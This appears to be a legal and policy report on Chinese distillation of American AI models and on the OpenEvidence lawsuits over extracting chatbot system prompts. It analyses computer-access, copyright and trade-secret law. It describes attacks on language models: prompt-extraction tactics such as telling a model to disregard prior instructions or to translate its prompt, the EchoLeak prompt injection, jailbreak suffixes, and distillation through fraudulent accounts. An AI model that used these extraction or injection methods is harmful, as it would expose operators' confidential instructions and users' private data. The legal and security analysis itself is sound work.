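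Chinese researchers have also published descriptions of how they used American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. In April 2025, researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers including staff of the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate agents.

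Anyone can read these papers, so they are the easiest evidence to check. But they describe open, small-scale research and don't confirm Anthropic's accounts of fake identities or millions of exchanges. They do show that training on American models' answers was normal enough in China for researchers to report it under their own names.

### How much difference does distillation make?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. In their advisory, the agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' work. That inference is weak, because the number of queries a company sends doesn't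 show how much its model improved.

Nathan Lambert's view falls between the two. He thinks copied data helps most when a model first learns to reason, but can't replace the model's own reinforcement learning.

Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange gives a sense of the amounts in Anthropic's February account. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between

$$150{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 1.5 \text{ billion}$$

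and 3.75 billion tokens. Moonshot's would come to 34–85 billion, and MiniMax's to 130–325 billion. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1's reasoning takes about 4 billion. On these figures, even DeepSeek's campaign could have supplied a useful set of examples, and the other two companies had far more than one such set requires. But many of the exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumes. Grading an answer, for instance, needn't take more than a few words of output.

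Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It doesn't say how large the gains were or describe the student models it trained.

How a company fares when copying gets harder may be better evidence. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. According to one person familiar with the matter, this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI relied on distillation enough that losing it delayed the model. But this is only one anonymous account, and Z.AI still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets this model match others three or four times its size.

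According to Axios, Kratsios argued in April that companies that build their abilities on distillation may have trouble keeping them as American defences improve. The Shanghai researchers who trained a student model on o1's answers warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original research and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs.

### Replies and the charge of hypocrisy

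The accused companies have said little in public. When TechInformed covered Anthropic's February accusations, none of the three companies had replied. Alibaba didn't respond to Reuters about its published research, and Z.AI didn't immediately respond to questions about its delayed model.

China's foreign ministry called the White House's accusation in April "slander", according to 4o4 AI's summary of an Ars Technica report. Chinese officials were milder in private talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but they don't direct companies to distil American models.

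Critics in the United States have accused the American companies of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing the companies over this. After Anthropic's February post, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale".

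Just Security answers that the Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded access controls. An author can sue an American AI company in an American court, whereas the Chinese companies face few consequences. The United States also has a security interest in keeping advanced abilities from the Chinese military, regardless of how American companies got their training data.

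This answer works better for some of the accusations than for others. Anthropic describes proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, and use API credentials stolen from legitimate customers. That would be wrong regardless of what Anthropic had done with other people's books. But authors, like AI companies, can complain that others are taking value they didn't pay to create. An AI company that says training on public text is fair use has to explain why training on text it sold to a customer is different. It can point to its contract with the customer, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' output to develop competing models. The security argument gives no reason to object to xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models.

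### What governments have done

In a memorandum from Kratsios to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International. It also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, TechRadar reported.

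The administration objects to large-scale, covert copying, not to distillation in general. In July, when Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable, he also said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). This distinction lets the administration threaten Chinese developers without restricting the open models that many American businesses use.

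Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the government could sanction overseas models built by stealing from American companies. The Commerce Department could also add companies to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) said on 15 October that the government hadn't listed any company over distillation. A month later, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging it to do so.

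Adding a company to the Entity List may not achieve much by itself. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military, yet Anthropic still counted 3.4 million exchanges from the company in the summer of 2026. The list controls what American companies export, and Zhipu accessed Claude through fraudulent accounts. Just Security therefore proposes starting with the Entity List, then cutting the companies off from American cloud computing and sanctioning individual staff and proxy operators. If the campaigns continued, the government would block the companies' assets and dealings altogether.

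Congress has several bills before it:

- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) is aimed directly at distillation. Even Keel News (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously backed a bill on the subject in April, but H.R. 8283 was still not law on 15 November, when Hansen called for its passage.
- A bipartisan bill would have NIST write guidance on defending against distillation. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on it on 22 October.
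- The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. It would also cover models distilled from the banned ones.

The last two would punish Chinese companies by closing a market to them, whether or not they had copied anything. Both were still proposals in mid-October. Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

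The strongest measure now in force is a Commerce Department rule that isn't formally about distillation. Since 19 November, it has used licence requirements to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power completely. The rule could also push Z.AI's delayed GLM-5.5 into 2027. It will make the effect of anti-distillation defences harder to measure, because the same companies are losing access to chips and to American models' answers at about the same time.

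Martindale (2026) reported in September, in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, that China had warned of "countermeasures" against any attempt to constrain its AI models. American AI companies sell little in China, so Just Security expects that China's most effective response to further US action would be to restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States has almost no domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

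## Is it unlawful to trick a rival's chatbot into revealing its instructions?

American courts have little hold over a company that operates only in China, but they can hear disputes between competitors that both sell in the United States. Even so, no American court has reached a final decision on whether it is illegal to trick a chatbot into revealing its system prompt. Three lawsuits that OpenEvidence, the AI reference service for doctors, filed in 2025 came closest:

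| Defendant | Filed | Federal court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025 | Massachusetts | Withdrawn in October 2025 and merged into the Doximity suit |
| Doximity | June 2025 | Massachusetts | Settled in October 2026 |
| Veracity Health | June 2025 | Northern California | Settlement reported in October 2025 |

### What OpenEvidence accused Pathway of doing

Anyone can ask the public version of OpenEvidence two questions a week. Healthcare professionals can use a more powerful version without limit if they register with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the American government assigns to healthcare providers.

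In its complaint of 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence accused Louis Mullie, a co-founder of the Canadian company Pathway Medical, of using the National Provider Identifier of a real medical professional in Florida to register in September 2024. On 9 November, Mullie allegedly made dozens of attempts to get the system prompt. Some inputs asked a medical question and then requested the prompt. Others misspelled the request, told the model to disregard what came before, or asked what instructions would make another AI answer like OpenEvidence's. Mullie also typed a taunt in gaming slang, which OpenEvidence presented as evidence of malice.

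On 19 December, OpenEvidence sent a letter demanding that Pathway stop and explain what it had taken. Pathway offered a "voluntary pause", called the inputs "benign" and compared them to benchmarking. OpenEvidence then sued for trade-secret theft, unauthorised computer access, breach of contract, circumvention of copyright protections, and unfair competition under Massachusetts law. It wanted to inspect every version of Pathway's source code, and it asked the court to order the destruction of any product derived from its confidential information.

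OpenEvidence was much less definite about whether the attempts had worked. It alleged that Pathway had obtained all or part of the prompt and used it in its own product, but only "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff suspects but can't yet show.

### Pathway's answer

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, filed in June 2025, describes the alleged cyberattacks as a single 15-minute chat. According to Pathway, the chatbot replied each time with some version of "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." Pathway also said that Mullie had registered under his own name and email address, and that as a Canadian doctor he had no NPI to enter. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenEvidence's account, since Mullie could have entered his own name with someone else's number.

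Pathway has the better argument on whether anything leaked. OpenEvidence runs the chatbot and gave Pathway a log of what Mullie typed, but its complaint leaves out the chatbot's answers. If one of them had contained the system prompt, OpenEvidence would have had a strong reason to say so. It suggested that Pathway might have used other accounts that OpenEvidence hadn't found, and pointed to how quickly Pathway's product had grown and how similar its features were to OpenEvidence's.

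Pathway accused OpenEvidence of false registration too. It said that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering, who isn't a doctor, had opened a Pathway account as a credentialed physician, and that other OpenEvidence staff had used placeholder or invalid NPIs. This wouldn't be a defence if Mullie had broken the law, but it would make it harder for OpenEvidence to persuade a jury that false registration was shocking conduct in this industry.

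### How the lawsuits ended

Doximity runs a professional network for doctors and sells its own AI tools. According to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*, OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors and used prompt injection to get OpenEvidence's proprietary code. The defendants included Doximity's chief technology officer and its director of AI products.

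In August 2025 Doximity announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway on 23 October, keeping the right to bring the claims again, because it was more efficient to pursue them in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). A week later, OpenEvidence's lawyers told the court in California that the company had settled with Veracity Health, which it had accused of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service to get information from its product. The settlement terms weren't immediately available (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025)).

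On 29 October OpenEvidence added Pathway to the Doximity suit and dropped its trade-secret claim, according to Doximity's annual report, *4Q26 10K* (2026). It also dropped its claim about copyright protections, leaving four claims: unauthorised computer access, breach of contract, unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense) and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's physical property, in this case computers). Without the trade-secret claim, OpenEvidence no longer had to identify its secret or prove that a rival had acquired it. Pathway had already complained that OpenEvidence hadn't shown its system prompt to the court, even under seal.

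Doximity countersued for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices. It said OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*. Doximity and Pathway later accused OpenEvidence of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation".

On 22 January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns ruled on both sides' motions to dismiss. He dismissed OpenEvidence's trespass claim and Pathway's counterclaims for false advertising and unfair business practices, and allowed everything else to continue. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim. He therefore found OpenEvidence's claim of unauthorised access plausible, but did not decide whether Doximity had done anything wrong. Doximity's summary of the ruling leaves out his reasons, so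 it doesn't show whether he relied on the false credentials, the prompts or both. It is therefore unclear from the summary whether the same claim could proceed against someone who asked a chatbot for its prompt without using false credentials.

OpenEvidence and Doximity were still exchanging evidence when they reached an agreement in principle on 15 October 2026. The next day, they asked the court to permanently dismiss all claims and counterclaims. OpenEvidence then faced a deadline to hand over important messages, after a dispute about its messaging app's history. These details come from 何 (2026), *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, a Taiwanese report that draws on the trade publication Fierce Healthcare. Hughes (2026), *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, also reported the settlement.

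### What counts as unauthorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. To win under it, a company has to show that the defendant obtained information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or going beyond the access it had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The computer must be "protected", which in practice includes almost any computer connected to the internet. A company suing for damages usually also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Courts tend to read the law narrowly because the same wording defines crimes.

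The Supreme Court interpreted part of this wording in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a law-enforcement database. His job gave him access to the database, but his department's rules allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the statute covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not people who misuse information they are allowed to obtain. The Court compared this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. It left open whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, or whether contracts and policies can count too.

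The following year, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ had collected information from LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and LinkedIn had told it to stop. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reads the decision as holding that scraping publicly available data isn't access without authorisation. In the Court's metaphor, a public page has no gate. The case reached the appeals court early, on a request for a temporary order, so the judges were assessing what the parties were likely to prove.

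Neither case involved a chatbot, and Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind courts in Massachusetts. The cases still suggest how a judge might approach false credentials and trick prompts, two tactics that raise different legal questions.

**Using a false credential** is fairly similar to getting past a closed gate. OpenEvidence required an NPI for the full version, and Mullie allegedly used one that wasn't his. Pathway Medical replied that the CFAA doesn't apply because anyone could use OpenEvidence's website without logging in. But the public could ask only two questions a week, so Mullie could make dozens of attempts in one chat only if he had got past that limit. OpenEvidence also says the public version used a model trained on less data.

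Pathway's stronger point is that Mullie was a doctor. Under OpenEvidence's terms, the service is for "physicians and other healthcare professionals", and its complaint doesn't explain how a foreign doctor without an NPI should register. If OpenEvidence would have let him in anyway, the false NPI made little difference. Engineers who posed as doctors, as Doximity's allegedly did, couldn't make that argument.

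A trick prompt is harder to fit into the statute. Suppose a doctor with a genuine NPI registers honestly and then persuades the chatbot to reveal its instructions. OpenEvidence could argue that it put the system prompt off limits by training the model not to disclose it, so the doctor entered a closed area. The doctor could answer that OpenEvidence invited questions and the model answered this one. The model uses the system prompt for every answer, so the prompt isn't in a separate folder that the doctor broke into.

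The doctor's argument seems stronger, partly because the CFAA is a criminal law. If a clever question were enough to violate it, many hobbyists and researchers would risk prosecution. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) quotes James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, who calls being the first to get a model to reveal its prompt "a competitive sport". Amid the same coverage, Agatha Liu, a lawyer at Duane Morris, told Bloomberg Law that the practice is undesirable but "not terribly illegal". But courts haven't settled the point, and the three OpenEvidence suits couldn't have tested it on its own, since OpenEvidence alleged in each that the defendants had also gained access improperly.

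An injection that retrieves other people's data would be easier to treat as hacking. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an attacker with no account could have obtained an employee's private files. The employee had permission to see those files and the attacker didn't, so the attacker would have crossed a real access boundary by getting the employee's assistant to fetch them.

### What a company has to prove besides lack of permission

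Pathway also argued that it hadn't "obtained information", because the chatbot had refused to reveal anything proprietary. This is a good defence against the accusation about prompts, but it is less convincing on the false credential, because the statute doesn't require the information to be secret. Ordinary medical answers might count if someone could get them only by registering falsely.

The two companies also disagreed about loss. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts connected with Pathway. Pathway Medical, quoting *Van Buren*, answered that Congress was concerned with technological harm such as corrupted files, and that blocking a competitor doesn't count. But the statute's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so at least some of the money spent on the investigation probably qualifies, but only if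 Mullie's access was unlawful.

A warning letter can strengthen a company's case. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit said that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough by itself to violate the CFAA. But it held Power Ventures liable because the company kept accessing Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter withdrawing permission. OpenEvidence similarly alleged that Pathway accessed its service again after its letter of December 2024. However, the last access OpenEvidence gives a date for was on 19 December, the day it sent the letter, so a court would want to know whether anyone at Pathway had read it by then.

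In March 2026, a California judge relied on *Power Ventures* to order the AI company Perplexity to keep its shopping agent off Amazon. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the law by continuing after Amazon told it to stop, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. The deciding issue was whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The agent works inside the customer's browser. It sends screenshots to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but only the browser communicates with Amazon.

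Nobody disputes that Mullie typed his own questions, but the Amazon decision could matter more when a rival gets its answers through somebody else. If a company distributed a browser agent that queried a competitor's chatbot from its users' own accounts, the company could argue that the users had accessed the chatbot and the company hadn't. The competitor would reply that, unlike Amazon's shoppers, the users weren't acting for their own purposes. The company's argument wouldn't help a developer that opened accounts itself under false names. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of doing this through proxy services.

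### What terms of use can forbid

Contract law avoids many of these difficulties. An operator's terms can forbid customers to impersonate anyone, try to extract the system prompt or train a competing model. If a customer agrees and then does one of these things, the operator doesn't have to prove that the conduct was hacking.

OpenEvidence says its terms prohibit prompt injection, but none of the clauses it quotes mentions it by name. One forbids impersonation, and another requires accurate registration details. If Mullie entered someone else's NPI, he probably broke both. A third forbids searching the service with scripts, scrapers and similar tools, but exempts ordinary web browsers. Mullie seems to have typed his questions by hand, so this clause probably doesn't apply. A fourth forbids attempts "to circumvent any protective technological measure". Whether a trick prompt breaks that clause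 depends on whether a model's training to refuse counts as such a measure, which is also the central question under copyright law.

The operator first has to show that there was a contract. Under OpenEvidence's terms, using the service counts as accepting them. Pathway Medical argued that Massachusetts courts don't enforce terms that users never had to accept, and cited *Cullinane v. Uber* (2018). This is a good defence for someone who used the public version without an account. It is weaker for Mullie, who registered. But the plaintiffs in *Cullinane* had also registered, and the appeals court still refused to hold them to Uber's terms because the link to the terms wasn't conspicuous enough on the sign-up screens. An operator can largely avoid the problem by making users tick a box to accept the terms.

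Damages are a bigger problem. Contract law normally compensates a company for what it lost, and if the chatbot refused every request, OpenEvidence may have lost little beyond the time it spent investigating. Pathway asked OpenEvidence what harm it had suffered and said it never got an answer. OpenEvidence's best remedy might have been a court order keeping Pathway off its service. Judge Stearns allowed the contract claim in the Doximity case to continue, so he evidently didn't consider these objections fatal at that stage.

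Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that a company can't make information secret by "slapping" a reverse-engineering ban on an AI product and then releasing it to the public. The ban could still support a contract claim against a customer who accepted it, but it wouldn't bind anyone who later read the prompt in a public collection on GitHub.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans on training competing models likewise bind only the people who agreed to them. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so Anthropic would have to look for a contract with the seller. Even against a direct customer, the operator has to prove what happened on the rival's computers and then collect damages from a company that may have no assets in the United States.

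Federal copyright law may also override some of these terms. It governs who may copy published material, and a court can reject a state-law contract claim that conflicts with it. In May 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by X (formerly Twitter) against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public web data, partly for this reason. An AI company could face the same objection if it used its terms to control what customers do with text it doesn't own the copyright to. It could answer that it is enforcing a promise made by its own paying customer, whereas X was trying to control posts that its users had written and that anyone could read. Neither argument is clearly right, and the OpenEvidence cases didn't involve a ban on training.

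### Is a guardrail an access control?

Section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The classic example is breaking the encryption on a film. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (Sookman, 2025) sets out the two relevant definitions. A measure controls access if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to get to the work. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting the work, or doing anything else to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure.

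OpenEvidence claimed that its system prompt was copyrighted code, and that its access controls included its NPI check, its passwords and the model's built-in refusals. Earlier decisions weaken its argument about the NPI check and passwords. A Massachusetts federal court held in 2024 that entering a valid username and password isn't circumvention, even if the person has no right to use them, because the access control works as intended. Pathway Medical relied on this ruling and also argued that a barrier on one route doesn't control access if the owner leaves another route open.

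The fullest official discussion of guardrails is in the US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Every three years the Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201. In 2024 it considered one for researchers who test AI systems for bias and other faults, often by jailbreaking them. The Office recommended against an exemption, mainly because it thought section 1201 didn't prohibit the methods the researchers described. It worried that granting one would imply that the section did prohibit them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning behind the refusal "good news" for researchers.

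The Office looked at three kinds of guardrail: filters outside the model, system prompts that tell the model how to behave, and training that makes it refuse some requests. It concluded that none controls access to a work. A user doesn't need a password or other special information to get an answer, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts will pass the filters. The line between permitted and forbidden prompts is also blurred. The Office cited a test of 200 requests in which a filter blocked 97–99% of the harmful ones but also 2–5% of the helpful ones.

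Even if guardrails did control access, the Office doubted that a jailbreak would count as circumvention, because the system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. The closest example to traditional circumvention was adding a string of seemingly random text to a request, but the Office thought that even this might not bypass the model's training any more than a cleverly worded question does.

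The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises on these requests, agreed with most of this except the part about system prompts. It argued that if a model's training normally stops it from revealing its system prompt, someone who uses a jailbreak to get the prompt has circumvented a technical measure.

NTIA identified a gap in the Office's reasoning. The Office observed that most prompts get an answer, which shows that guardrails don't block access to the chatbot or its output. But the work at issue in OpenEvidence's case is the system prompt, which most prompts don't reveal. NTIA's view also has a problem under the statute. An access control is something that a person with the owner's authority can get through by supplying the right information, such as a password. Ordinary users of a chatbot have no authorised way to unlock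 its system prompt, and training a model not to reveal it is more like telling an employee not to discuss something than like locking it away.

Judge Sidney Stein took a similarly narrow view of access controls in a case against OpenAI in December 2025. The publisher Ziff Davis had complained that OpenAI ignored its robots.txt file, which website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Stein ruled that the file wasn't an access control and that ignoring it wasn't circumvention, as Sookman explains. His *Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed two of the publisher's claims and allowed most of the others to continue. The ruling would make it harder for an AI company, including OpenAI, to argue that a line in a system prompt forbidding disclosure is an access control. The comparison isn't exact, because a refusal-trained model does stop many requests, while a robots.txt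 file can't stop a visitor that disregards it.

Section 1201 also seems of little use against large-scale distillation. The Copyright Office and NTIA both thought opening a new account after a ban isn't circumvention, and neither thought section 1201 covers the methods they considered for getting around rate limits.

The Office's views don't bind a court, and it was considering research methods, not copying by a competitor, so a judge could still adopt NTIA's position on system prompts. Judge Stearns didn't have to choose between the two views because OpenEvidence had dropped its section 1201 claim before he ruled.

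## When is extraction trade-secret theft, and what are the penalties?

The OpenEvidence suits ended without a ruling on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret. The main federal trade-secret law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), which lets the owner of a secret sue anyone who misappropriates it. Nearly every state has a similar law. The owner must show that the Act covers this kind of information, that the information was valuable because it was secret, and that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent when the defendant knew or should have known that it had been improperly obtained.

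### Is there a secret to steal?

The Act covers "all forms and types" of business and technical information, including plans, compilations, methods and code, according to the text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. A system prompt is a written document, so it easily fits this description. A reasoning trace probably does too, although the model writes each one in response to a customer's question.

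A model's abilities are harder to describe as information. An AI company's weights and training methods are secret, but a rival that distils the model obtains only answers, each of which the company chose to sell. The company's best argument is probably that millions of answers together form a compilation, which can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public.

The information must also have value because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. A few lines about tone wouldn't qualify, but a long set of specialist rules might. However, Serpa and colleagues found that many models will repeat text from their prompts if a user asks for a translation or a paraphrase, so a defendant could argue that competitors can readily find out anything a product outputs on request.

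There is better evidence that reasoning traces are valuable. In the experiments by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, a student model learned far more from DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning than from its answers alone. But anyone can read R1's reasoning, so an AI company would still have to show that its hidden traces are worth more than the ones a rival can collect freely.

Reasonable measures don't have to be perfect. The owner of a system prompt could point out that it monitors use and trained the model to refuse to reveal the prompt. A defendant would quote OWASP's advice not to treat a system prompt as a secret, and ask why the owner relied on refusals that often fail. Anthropic has a stronger case for its hidden reasoning, because its API returns only a coded reference to it. To protect a model's abilities, an owner can use account checks and terms of use to limit who may use the model and for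 what purpose, but every user still sees how it behaves.

### Reverse engineering or improper means?

The DTSA's definition of improper means includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy, and electronic espionage. It excludes "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means of acquisition". In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court described reverse engineering as starting with a known product and working backward to discover how it was made. A company may therefore buy a competitor's machine and take it apart.

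Asking a chatbot questions and studying the answers looks like reverse engineering, because the operator put the product on sale and every answer reveals something about its behaviour. A rival that works out a system prompt from the product's behaviour has a good defence, and so does one that writes a similar prompt independently.

False identities weaken this defence because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means, but the lie must have helped the rival get the secret. A false name may not matter if the operator would have given the rival the same access under its real name. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese developer that used a false identity to open an account got access it would not otherwise have had.

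It is less clear whether lying to the model counts as misrepresentation. A user who claims to be the system's administrator makes a false statement, but no person at the company relies on it. The company could argue that it delegated disclosure decisions to its software, and the user could answer that misrepresentation means deceiving a person. Some extraction methods, such as asking the model to translate its prompt, involve no false statement.

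Breaking the terms of use isn't necessarily improper either. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California dismissed a trade-secret claim against a company accused of reverse engineering trial software despite a licence that forbade it. The breach could support a contract claim, but it didn't make reverse engineering an improper means under California law. The DTSA does list breaching a promise of secrecy as improper means, but an AI company can hardly claim that its customers owe it secrecy about ordinary answers, which they're free to publish.

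### Compulife and the robot

The best precedent for treating large-scale automated collection as improper involves Compulife, which sells software that compares life insurers' prices. Compulife keeps an encrypted database of rates, some of which it receives before publication, and charges insurance agents for access. It also ran a website where anyone could get unlimited free quotes from the database without accepting any terms.

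In September 2016 some competitors had a hired hacker copy Compulife's insurance quotes. According to the trial judge's findings, reprinted in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a computer in Jerusalem sent more than 800,000 automated requests in four days, over two per second, for quotes in one New York postal code and one in Florida. Compulife's expert estimated that this produced 43.5 million quotes, or about 54 per request, which is possible because the database covers dozens of insurers. The appeals court gave a range of 3 million to 43.5 million. The competitors put the quotes on their own websites, and the expert found Compulife's digital watermarks in the quotes there.

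The competitors won the first trial in 2018 because anyone could get each quote free. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, sent the case back. It held that taking enough public quotes must at some point amount to taking the secret database. It added that Compulife had allowed the public to take as many quotes "as is humanly possible", but a robot could take far more. The judges compared the robot's copying to a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont chemical plant to learn a secret process. The photographers had broken no law, but the court in that case still considered their methods improper.

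Compulife won the second trial, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld its trade-secret victory in August 2024. Brasher (2024), writing for the court in *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*, said that scraping may be "perfectly legitimate", but these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work. Nobody knew what share of the database they had taken, but the court accepted that it was enough to be a competitive threat, partly because Compulife lost sales afterwards.

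One defendant, David Rutstein, also emailed Compulife in 2011 and gave the impression that he worked for two of its licensed customers. An employee sent him code that connected his website to the database, and later testified that he wouldn't have if he had known the truth. The trial judge found that this was misrepresentation and therefore an improper means. Anthropic's allegations about fake accounts resemble Rutstein's email more than the scraping.

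### How far does the comparison with AI models hold?

The argument that robots collect data faster than a person could doesn't work well for an API, because companies sell APIs for software to use. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026, one person could have typed the average account's requests, but the total across thousands of allegedly fraudulent accounts was far more than one person could collect. Anthropic would therefore do better to rely on the false identities than on the use of robots.

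The rival also takes something different from what Compulife's competitors took. Each quote they collected came from Compulife's database, and enough quotes gave them a usable copy of part of it. A model's answers aren't pieces of its weights, and a student model trained on them ends up with different weights. An AI company could reply that the Eleventh Circuit considered the competitive threat and didn't require a complete copy. But lawful reverse engineering can also produce a competitive product, so lost sales can't prove that a rival acquired a secret.

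The comparison with *Compulife* is weakest on reverse engineering, the defence an accused distiller is most likely to raise. The defendants never argued that they had reverse-engineered anything, as the court noted in 2020. The court also analysed the case under Florida's trade-secret law, which lacks the DTSA's express exception for reverse engineering. The judges noticed the difference but assumed, as the parties seemed to, that the two laws had the same standard.

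Diaz and colleagues, who represented Rutstein's son, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. They argued that the DTSA exempts every lawful means of acquisition, so if collecting public data by hand is lawful, collecting it by computer should be too. This is a strong reading of the text, but it doesn't help a rival that lied to get access. They also cited two lower-court decisions that scraping public pages isn't hacking, but those decisions concerned computer-access law. Diaz and colleagues concede in the petition that the federal appeals courts don't yet disagree.

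Judges outside the Eleventh Circuit don't have to follow *Compulife*. An AI company's strongest claim would probably be against a rival that used fake accounts to extract hidden reasoning. A claim over a system prompt is weaker if the prompt is generic or the model discloses it easily. The weakest claim would be against an openly registered customer that trained a model on ordinary answers. That customer may have broken its contract, but it's hard to identify a secret it took.

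### Why did xAI lose its case against OpenAI?

A company also has to connect the theft to the defendant. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025 after eight engineers and executives left, nearly all for OpenAI. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), one engineer reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another allegedly copied files that included a recording of Musk discussing the company's plans. Two of the employees exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they took material.

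Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026. She accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees, but found no facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged them to steal or that they had used stolen material at OpenAI. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient," she wrote. Mondaq groups the order with California decisions such as *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), and notes that courts there won't infer that an employee used trade secrets just because they took a similar job with a competitor.

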